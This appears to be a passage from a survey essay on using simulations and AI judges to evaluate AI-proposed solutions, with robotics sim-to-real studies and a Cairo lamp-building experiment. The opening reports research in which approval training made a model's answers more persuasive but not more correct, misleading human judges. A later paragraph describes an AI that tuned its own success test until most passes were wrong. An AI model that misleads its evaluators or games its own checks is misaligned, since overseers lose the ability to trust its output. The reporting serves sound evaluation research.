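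Nobody had used that judge to choose the program. When approval guides the choice, solutions can become more convincing without becoming better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a language model before and after training on human approval. People approved of its answers more after the training, but the answers weren't necessarily more correct. People's error rate in judging its computer programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts the same problem in AI-written research, where the remaining errors would be ones that human reviewers are unlikely to catch.

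Even without such training, a plan that experts like may not work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a research idea written by either an expert or an AI. Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more likely to be effective, giving them 6.0 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.8. Afterwards, other reviewers rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI's ideas fell to 4.1 and the experts' ideas stayed at 4.8. That final difference could be due to chance, but the larger drop for the AI's ideas almost certainly wasn't. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old.

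### How often people and AI judges miss flaws

AI judges are worst at noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no reviewer found were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. A judge examining the flu cure has to notice a similar gap if the simulation lacks the rule that makes the virus deadly.

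AI reviewers vary widely in quality. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while the weakest found less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

A judge that objects to everything would find every error, so it also matters how often a judge rejects good work. Three other studies measured this too. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 systems 90 AI-written corrections to a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code, and each reviewed every correction at three levels of effort. More effort helped, but even the best combination of system and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong corrections. The standard may have been too strict, because 32 of the 55 failed a test of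 something the original request may not have required.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 AI systems to judge 1,099 plans for machine-learning experiments before seeing any results. The correct answers came from expert reviews of the finished papers. *EduPanel* (2026) asked human experts to check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

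The last column of the table shows what these error rates would mean if only one solution in ten were sound to begin with.

| Judges | Flawed work accepted | Sound work rejected | Approved work that is sound, if 10% was at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers of code, all settings combined (Shen and colleagues) | 59% | 9% | 15% |
| AI judges of plans, ordinary instructions (Ho and colleagues) | 74% | 8% | 12% |
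| AI judges of plans, strict instructions (Ho and colleagues) | 20% | 64% | 17% |
| Human experts checking AI ratings (*EduPanel*) | 56% | 10% | 15% |

In every row, approval adds little. Strict instructions let through far fewer flawed plans, but they also eliminate most of the sound ones.

Judging a finished result is not always easier than judging a plan. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which Li and colleagues cite, compared thirteen AI judges of robots, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The 2,197 recorded attempts came from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The judges did well when they could see whether the right object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts touch, none scored above 0.60, and guessing would score 0.50. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to assume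 success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this.

An AI that builds its own test of success can do much worse. Li and colleagues describe one that tuned its test on sixteen attempts. The test later passed 699 attempts, and 91% of those passes were wrong.

A judge's objections are more useful than its approval, because people can check them. In Shen and colleagues' study, most rejections of wrong code identified the actual defect. If an AI judge objects that light is passing through a solid panel, one more run will show whether that is true. Different judges find different errors, so it also makes sense to use several, and they should include human experts. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist working with an AI on a particle detector had to correct a circular argument, some unsuitable choices of technology and a count that was wrong by a factor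 of two.

### Safeguards and what they cost

People can decide what would count as success before they see any solutions, which makes it harder to talk themselves into accepting an attractive one. But Armstrong's procedure relies on learning from bad results, so the first criteria will often be wrong. Shen and colleagues had this problem when they registered their hypotheses and their standard for a wrong correction in advance, then rechecked the 90 cases and changed 11 of the labels. They recorded the change as a departure from the plan and reported the results with both the old and new labels. A team using a simulation could do the same, though it would take some extra work and occasionally be embarrassing.

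The team can count the rounds with almost no effort by logging every run, including the rejected ones, and reporting the total with the solution. Limiting the number of rounds has a bigger downside, because the team may have to abandon a problem just before solving it.

The strongest protection is a test that nobody has used to choose or correct anything, such as a group of simulated patients that the team has never looked at. Such a test takes time to build and becomes less reliable each time the team uses it. Suppose a bad treatment has a 5% chance of passing. If the team tries 14 bad treatments on the same patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%, even if each attempt is independent. If the team also studies the failures and adjusts the next treatment in response, the patients are no longer a fresh test. Unseen patients also can't reveal a wrong rule in the simulation,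 because the same rule applies to them.

Better human review is possible too, but slow. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers scored AI-written proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident judgments raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. On the 92 clearest comparisons, people agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI system 60%. A reader on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the AI had been given enough resources to form a considered opinion. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since experts who share a mistaken belief will agree that a treatment works when it doesn't.

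## Varying the simulation to test whether the solution is general

A treatment that passes every check on one simulated patient may depend on something peculiar to that patient, such as a liver that breaks down drugs quickly or a tumour close to a large artery. Armstrong proposes trying other cancers in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, which can reveal such a dependence.

The AI can search for a cure to each cancer separately, so that people can compare its approaches. If it starves the tumour of blood in nine cases out of ten, that strategy probably doesn't depend on the details of any one case, and studying the tenth may reveal its limits. If it returns ten unrelated cures, people have learned little about how to treat an eleventh cancer. Alternatively, the AI can search once and be scored on all the cases together, so that a cure loses points if it only works in a patient whose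 liver processes drugs quickly.

People can treat the simulation rules they are unsure of the same way. If nobody knows how quickly a real liver clears the drug, they can make many versions of the simulation, each with the liver clearing it at a different speed, and ask the AI for a treatment that works in all of them.

### Choosing what to vary

The builders start by listing the features they are unsure of. For a cancer drug, these might include how fast the body clears the drug, the tumour's growth rate, the share of tumour cells that already resist it, and how often the patient forgets a pill. Features that made no difference when people changed them one at a time can usually stay fixed.

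Each remaining feature needs a range, preferably one based on data. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block, it varied the block's size by 5% either way, the masses by 50%, and the damping of the joints from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value. It centred many of these ranges on values it got by calibrating the simulation against the real hand. For a drug, the range should cover both the variation among real patients and the error in measuring that variation.

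Sampling each feature separately can produce patients who couldn't exist, such as one with a child's weight and an adult's heart. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that inconsistent combinations can cause a policy to learn the wrong things. Where records of real patients are available, sampling whole patients from them is safer.

The choice of ranges can make a large difference. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019), Vuong, Vikram and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots in one physics program and tested them in another. Ranges tuned to the second program gave scores 102% and 80% higher on average than reasonable defaults. But roboticists still set ranges largely by trial and error, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works.

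The builders must also decide how to combine the scores from different versions. Suppose treatment A scores 1 in 95 versions out of 100 and 0 in the other five, where it kills the patient, while treatment B scores 0.8 in all of them. A has the higher average, 0.95. But if the search averages only each treatment's worst ten versions, A gets 0.5 and B wins. He and Xu consider this method worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would be serious, but otherwise think it lowers performance needlessly. It also makes the ranges more important, because one impossible patient at the edge of a range can decide which treatment wins.

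Finally, the builders use some versions for the search and reserve the rest for testing. Neither the AI nor the people guiding it may look at the test versions until the search is over.

### What variation has done for robots

Domain randomisation, the method that Peng's and Muratore's teams used to train robots, works on the same principle. Tobin, Fong and colleagues reported an early success in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table in a webcam picture, but the training images were all crude and computer-drawn. Every surface had a random colour or pattern, and the lights and camera moved from one image to the next. The researchers hoped that with enough variety in training, the network would process a real picture as one more variation.

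On real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. But the networks worked only with the kinds of variety in their training images. When those images contained no other objects, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

The robot hand was harder, because the physics had to transfer as well as the pictures. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) counted how many times in a row the hand could turn a block to a requested position, up to a maximum of 50. The median was 50 in simulation. On the real hand, it was 13 after training with full variation and 0 after training with none. Each median comes from only ten trials, and the results with full variation ranged from 1 to 50. But the best trial without variation reached 6, so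 chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

A policy can score well in simulation and still have this kind of failure. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes policies for riding a bicycle along a trail. One policy trained without variation survived 95% of its simulated runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two trained with variation. Its simulated test was easier, though, because the researchers had switched the variation off there too. When it controlled the real bicycle, the robot shook violently and fell over at once.

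Domain randomisation is now standard for humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026). However, He and Xu found no independent replication of any transfer result in their collection, so the evidence comes almost entirely from the teams that developed the robots.

### One treatment for everyone, or one that adapts

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that a solution can work in many versions of a simulation either because the features that vary don't affect it or because it detects them and reacts.

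Suppose a drug works at blood levels between 10 and 20 units and is toxic above that, and some patients clear it four times as fast as others. The same dose then produces levels that differ by a factor of four, so no fixed dose is right for everyone. A policy that gives a small dose, measures the blood level and adjusts the dose could treat them all.

OpenAI's hand adapted in this way. Its policy had a memory, though nobody had programmed it to track the size of the block. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could tell from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with a memory had a median of 13 successes, compared with 3.5 for one without. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran those trials at different times, however, and repairs to the hand may have affected the comparison.

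An adaptive policy is harder to examine, because people have to know what it would do after every possible series of measurements. They also have to test it in versions of the simulation that change partway through, such as one where a patient's liver begins to fail in the third week. If clearance speed never changed during training, the policy might measure it once and then fail to respond to later signs of trouble.

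### When theory guarantees success

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which an adaptive policy will do well in reality without any training there. They consider a family of M versions of a simulation and assume that one of them is exactly the real world, though nobody knows which. Training returns the policy with the best average score over the family. The policy can earn up to 1 point at each of H steps, and its loss is how far it falls short, in the real world, of the best policy for the real world. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

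D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)),

where D limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any situation to any other. If the task becomes 100 times as long, the limit on the total loss grows only a little more than tenfold. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

The proof has two parts. First, suppose some strategy works out which version it is in, acts accordingly, and never loses more than C points in any version. The trained policy has the best average, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M versions add up to at most MC. None of these losses is negative, so its loss in any single version, including the real one, is also at most MC. The second part shows that such a strategy exists with a small C.

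The factor of M in the first part shows a risk in simpler uses of the method. Suppose one treatment comes within 0.01 of the best possible score in each of 100 versions. A different treatment could have the highest average and still score a full point below the best possible in one version, which might be the real one. This is another reason to look at the versions where a treatment does worst, as well as at its average.

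The theorem also covers infinite families, such as every friction value between two limits, if the policy scores about the same in versions close to the real world and training has some chance of drawing such versions. The main part of the bound is divided by that chance. If the builders double the range of each of ten features, the chance falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the guarantee becomes about a thousand times weaker, other things being equal.

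The policy must have a memory, because otherwise it can't work out which version it is in. It must also be able to get from any situation to any other. A robot arm usually meets this second condition, since it can move back from a wrong position, but medicine does not. Suppose there are two versions, one in which drug A cures the patient and drug B kills, and another in which the effects are reversed. If the only way to find out which version it is in is to give one of the drugs, every policy kills the patient in at least one version, and remembering the mistake doesn't help afterwards. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

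The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about treatments unless doctors can identify the patient's version before doing anything irreversible, for example with a blood test or a very small first dose. The simulation should let the AI use such tests.

### The cost of ranges that are too wide

Wider ranges are more likely to include the real conditions, but a solution that has to work across a wide range may work poorly in those conditions. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) measured this in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum that a motor had to swing up and balance. A second simulation stood in for reality, and the training program was not given its pendulum's mass or length. The scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

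A policy trained in simulation on an engineer's first guess of the pendulum's mass and length scored −771 on the hidden pendulum. One trained on a wide range of values that included the true ones scored −749, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A policy trained on values estimated from 50 runs of the hidden pendulum scored −337, and one trained on estimates from 10 runs scored −344.

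These results favour measurement more than most real problems would, because only two values were unknown and the simulation's equations were exactly right. The wide range may also have needed more training. In a variant where the first guess was further from the truth and no measurements were available, some variation did help.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a narrow range of variation often gave better results than none, but widening the range further could undo part of the gain. Variation also takes more computing time. OpenAI's robot hand needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn its task in a single version of the simulation, and about 100 years to do equally well with full variation.

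The builders can start with narrow ranges and widen them only as the solution succeeds, so they don't have to guess the right width in advance. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an automatic form of this, which OpenAI used in 2019 to train a robot hand to work on a Rubik's Cube. The point where widening has to stop can also show a treatment's limits. If the treatment works only until the liver clears the drug 2.5 times as fast as usual, and doctors have seen patients whose livers clear similar drugs 3 times as fast, it will fail for some real people.

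### What 300 successes prove

Suppose that after the search ends, people test the treatment on 300 unused versions drawn independently from the family, and it works in all of them. By the same calculation as for Kalai's tests of alignment processes, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on this family is below about 1%.

Each of Kalai's tests required training an AI from scratch, but testing a finished treatment takes only one run per version. Running the 30,000 versions needed for a limit of one failure in 10,000 may therefore be feasible. If the treatment fails once in 300 versions, the limit rises to about 1.6%. People have to report that failure rather than fix the treatment and count the other 299 versions as passes.

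The calculation does not hold if the 300 versions were also used to choose the treatment, because of simulation optimisation bias. Drawing new versions for the final test avoids this bias.

The versions also have to be independent. If the 300 versions are 30 patients, each in ten different rooms, and the treatment's success depends on the patient and not the room, they count as only 30 tests, and the limit is close to 10%.

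Even a correct limit applies only to the mix of versions in the family. Suppose 2% of the simulated patients have kidney disease, compared with 20% of the real ones. A treatment that fails in 45% of patients with kidney disease, and in nobody else, would fail in 0.9% of the simulated patients and 9% of the real ones. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the overall average, which would reveal this problem if each group were large enough. The 300 versions would include only about six patients with kidney disease, so people would have to deliberately draw more.

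### Errors that every version shares

Suppose the AI designs a virus that infects tumour cells and bursts them. The simulation includes the tumour, its blood supply and the virus, but no immune system. The builders vary the tumour's size, the blood flow and how fast the virus multiplies, and the treatment works in all 300 unused versions. In a real patient, antibodies might clear the virus before much of it reached the tumour. If so, the treatment would hardly ever work, even though its failure rate across the simulated versions was below 1%. Testing 30,000 versions would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them would include an immune system.

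Tobin and colleagues ran into the same limit with their images. They set some simulated images aside to check that the network hadn't merely adapted to the ones it trained on. But these also came from the simulator, so they couldn't show whether the network had adapted to the simulator itself. The network's error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation, about a third of its error on real photographs.

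OpenAI's hand failed in ways that hadn't occurred in any version of the simulation it trained in. Sometimes the edge of an object caught in a screw hole, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The researchers also tried a ball, which the hand could turn only a few times in a row. They suggest this was perhaps because they hadn't varied any of the settings for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

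Varying a number already in the simulation can sometimes make up for a missing mechanism. If the builders include versions in which the virus decays very quickly, those versions behave somewhat like patients with antibodies, and the treatment will fail in them. But if the builders take the range of decay rates from measurements in laboratory dishes, where there are no antibodies either, the range won't include decay that fast, and the simulations won't reveal the failure.

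Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, describe this limit mathematically for walking robots. They show that changing a simulated robot's mass, friction or other settings has the same effect as adding a twisting force at its joints. The simulator's equations determine which forces these changes can produce, and transfer is assured only if the difference between the real robot and the simulated one is equivalent to one of them. If real friction changes with speed in a way the equations leave out, no friction setting will reproduce it.

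### Different simulators and different rules

One partial remedy is to use simulators built by different people. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to copy 14 motions simultaneously in three physics engines, the programs that calculate how simulated bodies move and collide. The researchers then tested the policies in a fourth engine, MuJoCo, which they had not used in training. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded half a metre at any point.

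| Engine used for training | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 4% |
| All three | 93% | 100% | 56% |

The policies trained in a single engine show how much a solution can depend on its simulator. The Genesis policy succeeded every time in Genesis and almost never in IsaacGym, although the researchers had matched the engines' settings as closely as they could. A team that saw this result would know, before testing the policy on a real robot, that it relied on something specific to one simulator.

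The benefit of combining the engines is less clear. Policies trained in the combined engines had a success rate in MuJoCo 52.8 percentage points higher than those trained in IsaacSim alone, but only 6.4 points higher than those trained in IsaacGym alone. Lei and colleagues directly compared combining engines with ordinary domain randomisation for only one motion. Policies trained in one engine with varied settings succeeded in MuJoCo 10% of the time, while the policy trained in three engines succeeded every time. The researchers report that policies trained in the combined engines also worked on a real robot, but they give no success rates and no comparison with policies trained in a single engine.

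The paper includes a proof that a mixture of engines is closer to reality than any one of them. The proof assumes that reality is closer to some mixture of the engines than to the best single engine, which is what a user would want to know. If all the engines are wrong in the same direction, no mixture of them will match reality.

Different simulators can easily share the same omissions. Aljalbout and colleagues write that most robot simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid and that few include the battery, whose voltage drops under load. They also list wear and temperature changes among the effects that simulators often leave out. Four engines may differ in how they model a foot striking the floor and still all omit the drop in battery voltage.

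Having separate teams build simulators helps only if the teams make different mistakes. Suppose each of three teams has a one in five chance of leaving out the immune response. If they err independently, the chance that all three leave it out is under 1%. If they all work from the same textbook, that chance may be close to one in five. When their simulators disagree about a treatment, people know that at least one is wrong and can look for the reason. Agreement is weaker evidence that the simulators are right, especially on questions that no team thought to ask.

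The other remedy is to change the simulation's rules as well as its numbers. If biologists have two theories of how a tumour becomes resistant to a drug, the builders can write a version of the simulation for each. They can also write versions in which the immune response is absent, slow or violent. If a treatment works under both theories of resistance, there is no need to wait for biologists to settle which one is correct.

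The builders can add disturbances whose form is random to stand in for effects that nobody can specify. Cha and colleagues attach a small neural network to the simulated robot and give it new random weights at the start of each run. The network applies forces to the joints that depend on what the robot is doing, up to a fixed limit. They report that policies trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than policies trained by varying the simulator's settings, both in simulation and on a real 100-kilogram humanoid. OpenAI trained its robot hand with cruder stand-ins, including small random forces, delays and slack in the motors. Without them, the median score on the real hand fell from 13 to 2.

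Random variations can stand in for effects missing from a simulation, but they don't replace knowledge of the system. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which varying the physics wasn't enough, and whose developers first had to simulate its motors more accurately. The method also suits robots well because almost anything missing from the simulation, from a sticky gear to a soft floor, shows up as a force on some joint. The effects missing from a simulated patient don't all show up in one such way. Builders can randomly speed up the removal of the virus to account for antibodies, but the immune system can also overreact and kill the patient through fever and organ failure. A simulation that contains only a tumour, its blood supply and a virus has no other organs for a random disturbance to damage.

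## Measuring whether the simulation is accurate enough

Every simulation leaves something out, so people have to find out whether the omissions matter for the solution they want to use. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities that help with this. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The *performance gap*, which the simulation lemma bounds, is the difference between a given policy's scores in the two environments. Unlike the reality gap, it depends on the solution as well as the simulation.

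To measure the reality gap, people would put the simulation and the real system in the same state, take the same action in both and compare what happens next. They would average the differences over the situations that come up in reality. They would also have to compare the sensor readings. If a simulated blood test always gives the exact drug level and a real one can be 10% off, the simulation has a gap in perception even if its chemistry is perfect.

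### Why a crude simulation can be good enough

Aljalbout and colleagues write that an exact copy of reality can't be achieved in practice and isn't necessary, because a policy can tolerate some differences. In the earlier example, a drug is toxic at blood levels above 20 units. If the simulated body clears the drug 30% faster than a real one, real levels will be 1.3 times the simulated ones. A fixed dose that gives a simulated level of 15 gives a real level of 19.5, which is safe, but a dose that gives a simulated level of 18 gives a real level of 23.4, which is toxic. A policy that adjusts the dose to the measured blood level would correct for the error.

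A much more detailed simulation can still fail. If it copies every organ to within 1% but leaves out a reaction between two drugs, it may be excellent for testing either drug alone but useless for testing them together.

In *Agentic RSR*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had AI systems rebuild 18 robot workspaces as simulations, using video of each. Depths in the simulated scenes differed from the depths estimated from the video by 8 centimetres on average. An error of that size in an object's position would make a gripper miss the object. But the programs that an AI developed in these scenes located the objects again through the real robot's cameras instead of reusing the simulated positions. Of the 10 tasks these programs had completed in simulation, 8 also succeeded on the real robot.

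### Predicting scores, ranking solutions and certifying safety

The accuracy a simulation needs also depends on what people want to learn from it. Suppose three treatments really cure 60%, 50% and 40% of patients. A simulation that estimates the cure rates at 90%, 80% and 70% is 30 points too high on each but still ranks the treatments correctly. Another that estimates them at 54%, 56% and 40% is never more than 6 points off, yet it ranks the second-best treatment first. Neither set of estimates shows whether a treatment kills one patient in a thousand.

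The table compares simulated and real success for four systems in which an AI writes programs to control a robot. The figures for the first three come from Li, Feng and colleagues. The fourth, ReSkill, rebuilds a task in simulation from one human demonstration, and its figures come from the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* by Li and colleagues.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real success as a share of simulated |
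|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 50.0% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Instruct2Act | 7 of 18 tasks | 5 of 18 tasks | 71.4% |
| Agentic RSR | 10 of 18 tasks | 8 of 18 tasks | 80.0% |
| ReSkill | 72 of 80 trials | 62 of 80 trials | 86.1% |

Li, Feng and colleagues warn that the comparison is not paired, because the real tests didn't fully match the simulated tasks. The 51.1% for Code as Policies therefore doesn't mean that half of its simulated successes transferred. The real tests might have been easier or harder than the simulated ones. If they were harder, the ratio makes the simulation look worse than it was.

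Even when the tasks match, a ratio of two success rates can be misleading. Instruct2Act completed seven tasks in simulation and five in reality. The ratio would be 71.4% whether all of those five were among the seven or none were. The figure for Agentic RSR is more informative because it tracks the same tasks from simulation to reality. But with only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

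Building a simulation more carefully improves its predictions. Li and colleagues report that, for one two-armed robot, a default open-source simulation's predictions differed from the real scores by 17.5 points on average, compared with 7.0 for a carefully built one. They also describe a controller for robotic endoscopy that seemed promising in replays of recorded data but failed in all 16 physical attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop.

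#### Ranking

Robot simulations have done better at ranking. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to evaluate eight robot policies that people had already compared on real robots. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the simulated and real scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tracked policies through training. One that packed a soft toy did best after 5,000 rounds of training and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality, so people could have used the simulation to decide when to stop training. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores differed but rose and fell together on all four tasks.

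A correlation doesn't show how much real performance would be lost by relying on a wrong ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. To calculate it, researchers compare each policy with those the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real performance. They then average these differences over all the policies. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.911 and an average violation of 0.018, on a scale where 1 is complete success. The simulation's ranking mistakes were therefore mostly between policies that were about equally good.

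A high correlation can also come from a few easy comparisons. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that put toy kitchen items into a box, and paired every real trial with a simulated one. Across all four starting positions for the items, the correlation was 0.59. Without the hardest position, it fell to about −0.05. The simulated results reflected the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but didn't predict which items the robot would drop in the easy ones.

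This matters for Armstrong's proposal because the best candidates from a long search tend to be close in quality. The policies in these robot studies also came mostly from human demonstrations, and nobody had selected them for high scores in the simulator under test. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve real performance by optimizing a simulated score. A simulator that ranks ordinary policies accurately may therefore be less accurate on solutions that a search chose because the simulator scored them highly.

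#### Correcting the scores with real trials

Badithela and colleagues also show how to use a biased simulator without trusting it. They average the simulated scores over many cases, then add the average difference between real and simulated scores in a smaller set of paired trials:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If 700 simulated trials average 0.70, and real trials score on average 0.15 lower than the simulated trials they are paired with, the estimate of the real-world score is 0.55. This estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is, provided the pairs are a random sample of the cases people care about.

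The simulator's quality determines only how many real trials the method saves. With 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, the method saved no real trials when the correlation was −0.05, and 20% to 25% of them when it was 0.59 or 0.72. Even with a fairly good simulator, the saving was modest for a robot, though a saving of that size could be very valuable in medicine. More simulated runs help only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

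#### Safety

Measuring task success is different from measuring safety. On Li and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench, simulated robots with success rates above 90% still did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of their attempts. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that a simulator's predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to infer safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

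Certifying safety also requires the most accuracy. A simulation that gets the outcome right for 999 patients out of 1,000 would be excellent for predicting a cure rate. But it couldn't show that a treatment kills fewer than one patient in 10,000, because all the deaths could be among the patients it gets wrong.

### The desk lamps in Cairo

The desk-lamp project by Ahmed and Khalil shows how hard it is to measure accuracy when the problem involves people and a whole city. In October 2026, they asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI system, to build as many USB desk lamps as possible with 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two workers in Cairo. It directed the workers over chat for five shifts and produced two lamps.

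The AI had the right design early on. A technician next to an electronics shop wired a small light for 50 pounds, and a worker mounted it on a folding phone stand that cost 180. But the AI had bought only one of the shop's five stands. It then paid 600 pounds for labour and 865 for rides to have parts for six more lights wired on the other side of the city. It never obtained stands for them, and the second lamp stood on a piece of folded card.

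Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts from the record. The language model that plays the city is again GPT-6.1 Sol, working from the chats and the file of facts. Whatever the real workers saw stays the same in every run. For things the workers didn't see, such as the stock of other shops, Ahmed and Khalil drew five sets of plausible values at random to make five versions of the city.

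By default, the language model made the simulated world too easy, as when the untested cardboard lamps worked every time. It was also inconsistent. In one early run, it had the workers fail to find the delivery address without the internet, so 14 finished lamps never arrived. When the builders told it to include workers' mistakes, it produced only late reports and detours of a few minutes. They therefore instructed it to make problems with shops and rides as common as they had been in reality, and used a separate program to determine when a worker made a mistake and what kind.

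The builders ran the final version with and without a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who can wire them. The hint also includes a warning against rejecting stands because they look expensive. The table gives the average number of lamps delivered.

| AI manager | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The only real result to compare with these is that GPT-6.1 Sol had no finished lamp after two shifts. In the simulation without the hint, it delivered no lamps in three versions of the city, one in another and four in the last. These results are consistent with the real one, but those of many other simulations would be too. The simulated AI also repeated mistakes from the real shifts, such as buying too few stands. Ahmed and Khalil point out that they partly built in this resemblance by making stands scarce in the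 simulation after the real workers had trouble finding them.

#### Bias, estimation and coverage

Ahmed and Khalil divide the simulation's errors into three kinds, each with a different remedy.

*Bias* is the language model's departure from the facts it was given. In one run, the simulated technician refused three times to wire more lights, although the file allowed it. The AI manager then gave up a planned search for stands, and an auditor estimated a chance of about 45% that this reduced the number of lamps. People or AI auditors can find such errors by comparing each run with the file, but more real experiments wouldn't prevent them.

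*Estimation error* comes from having too few observations. One of the rates in the simulation is how often the technicians are late. With only five promised wiring times on record, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 27% to 85%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like the real one. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many cases, so estimating it to within 5 points would take about 260.

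*Coverage error* arises in situations that nobody observed, such as a visit to a shop whose stock the builders made up. Only observing more of the city reduces it, and none of Ahmed and Khalil's checks measures it. Ahmed and Khalil did measure how often the simulation used only the 23 businesses that the real workers or the AI had dealt with. Of the log entries that included any business's name, 75.1% included only names from those 23 in the runs with the hint, and 67.3% did in the runs without it.

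Both percentages overstate the coverage because they count mentions whether or not a decision depended on them, and because 59 of the values in the entries for the 23 businesses were also guesses. One of these guesses is how many lights the technician next door can wire in a day, which the simulation sets between 8 and 19, depending on the version. In the real project, he wired the light for the first lamp, and the later batch went elsewhere.

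That guess matters to the builders' own plan for delivering nine lamps, which relies on him to wire all the lights. The plan also needs more stands than the five the workers found in the real shop. Nobody had tried the plan with real workers when Ahmed and Khalil published their results, and they say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how an AI would do in the real city.

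It is also unclear whether the simulation made the plan look better or worse overall. The simulated technicians were too punctual, which made the plan look better than it should. Other errors made it look worse. All 44 long car rides in the final round ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in reality, and simulated shops failed to supply an item on the first request 83% of the time, compared with 63% in reality. Subtracting one set of errors from the other wouldn't give the overall error, because a late ride changes what the AI does next.

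### Guarantees that hold for another simulation

The simulation lemma can bound the performance gap if the simulation's error at each step is known. Ahmed and Khalil didn't estimate those errors, so they can't use the lemma to calculate a bound for their lamps. For simple machines, some engineers calculate the one-step error and design the controller to account for it.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start with simple equations for a small wheeled robot. Given the robot's state x and a command u, the equations predict the next state, f(x, u). A detailed simulator predicts a slightly different state, and its prediction varies from run to run. The *gap function* γ(x, u) is an upper limit on the distance between the equations' prediction and the simulator's average prediction. If the equations put the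 robot at 2.00 metres and γ is 0.05, the simulator's average position is between 1.95 and 2.05 metres.

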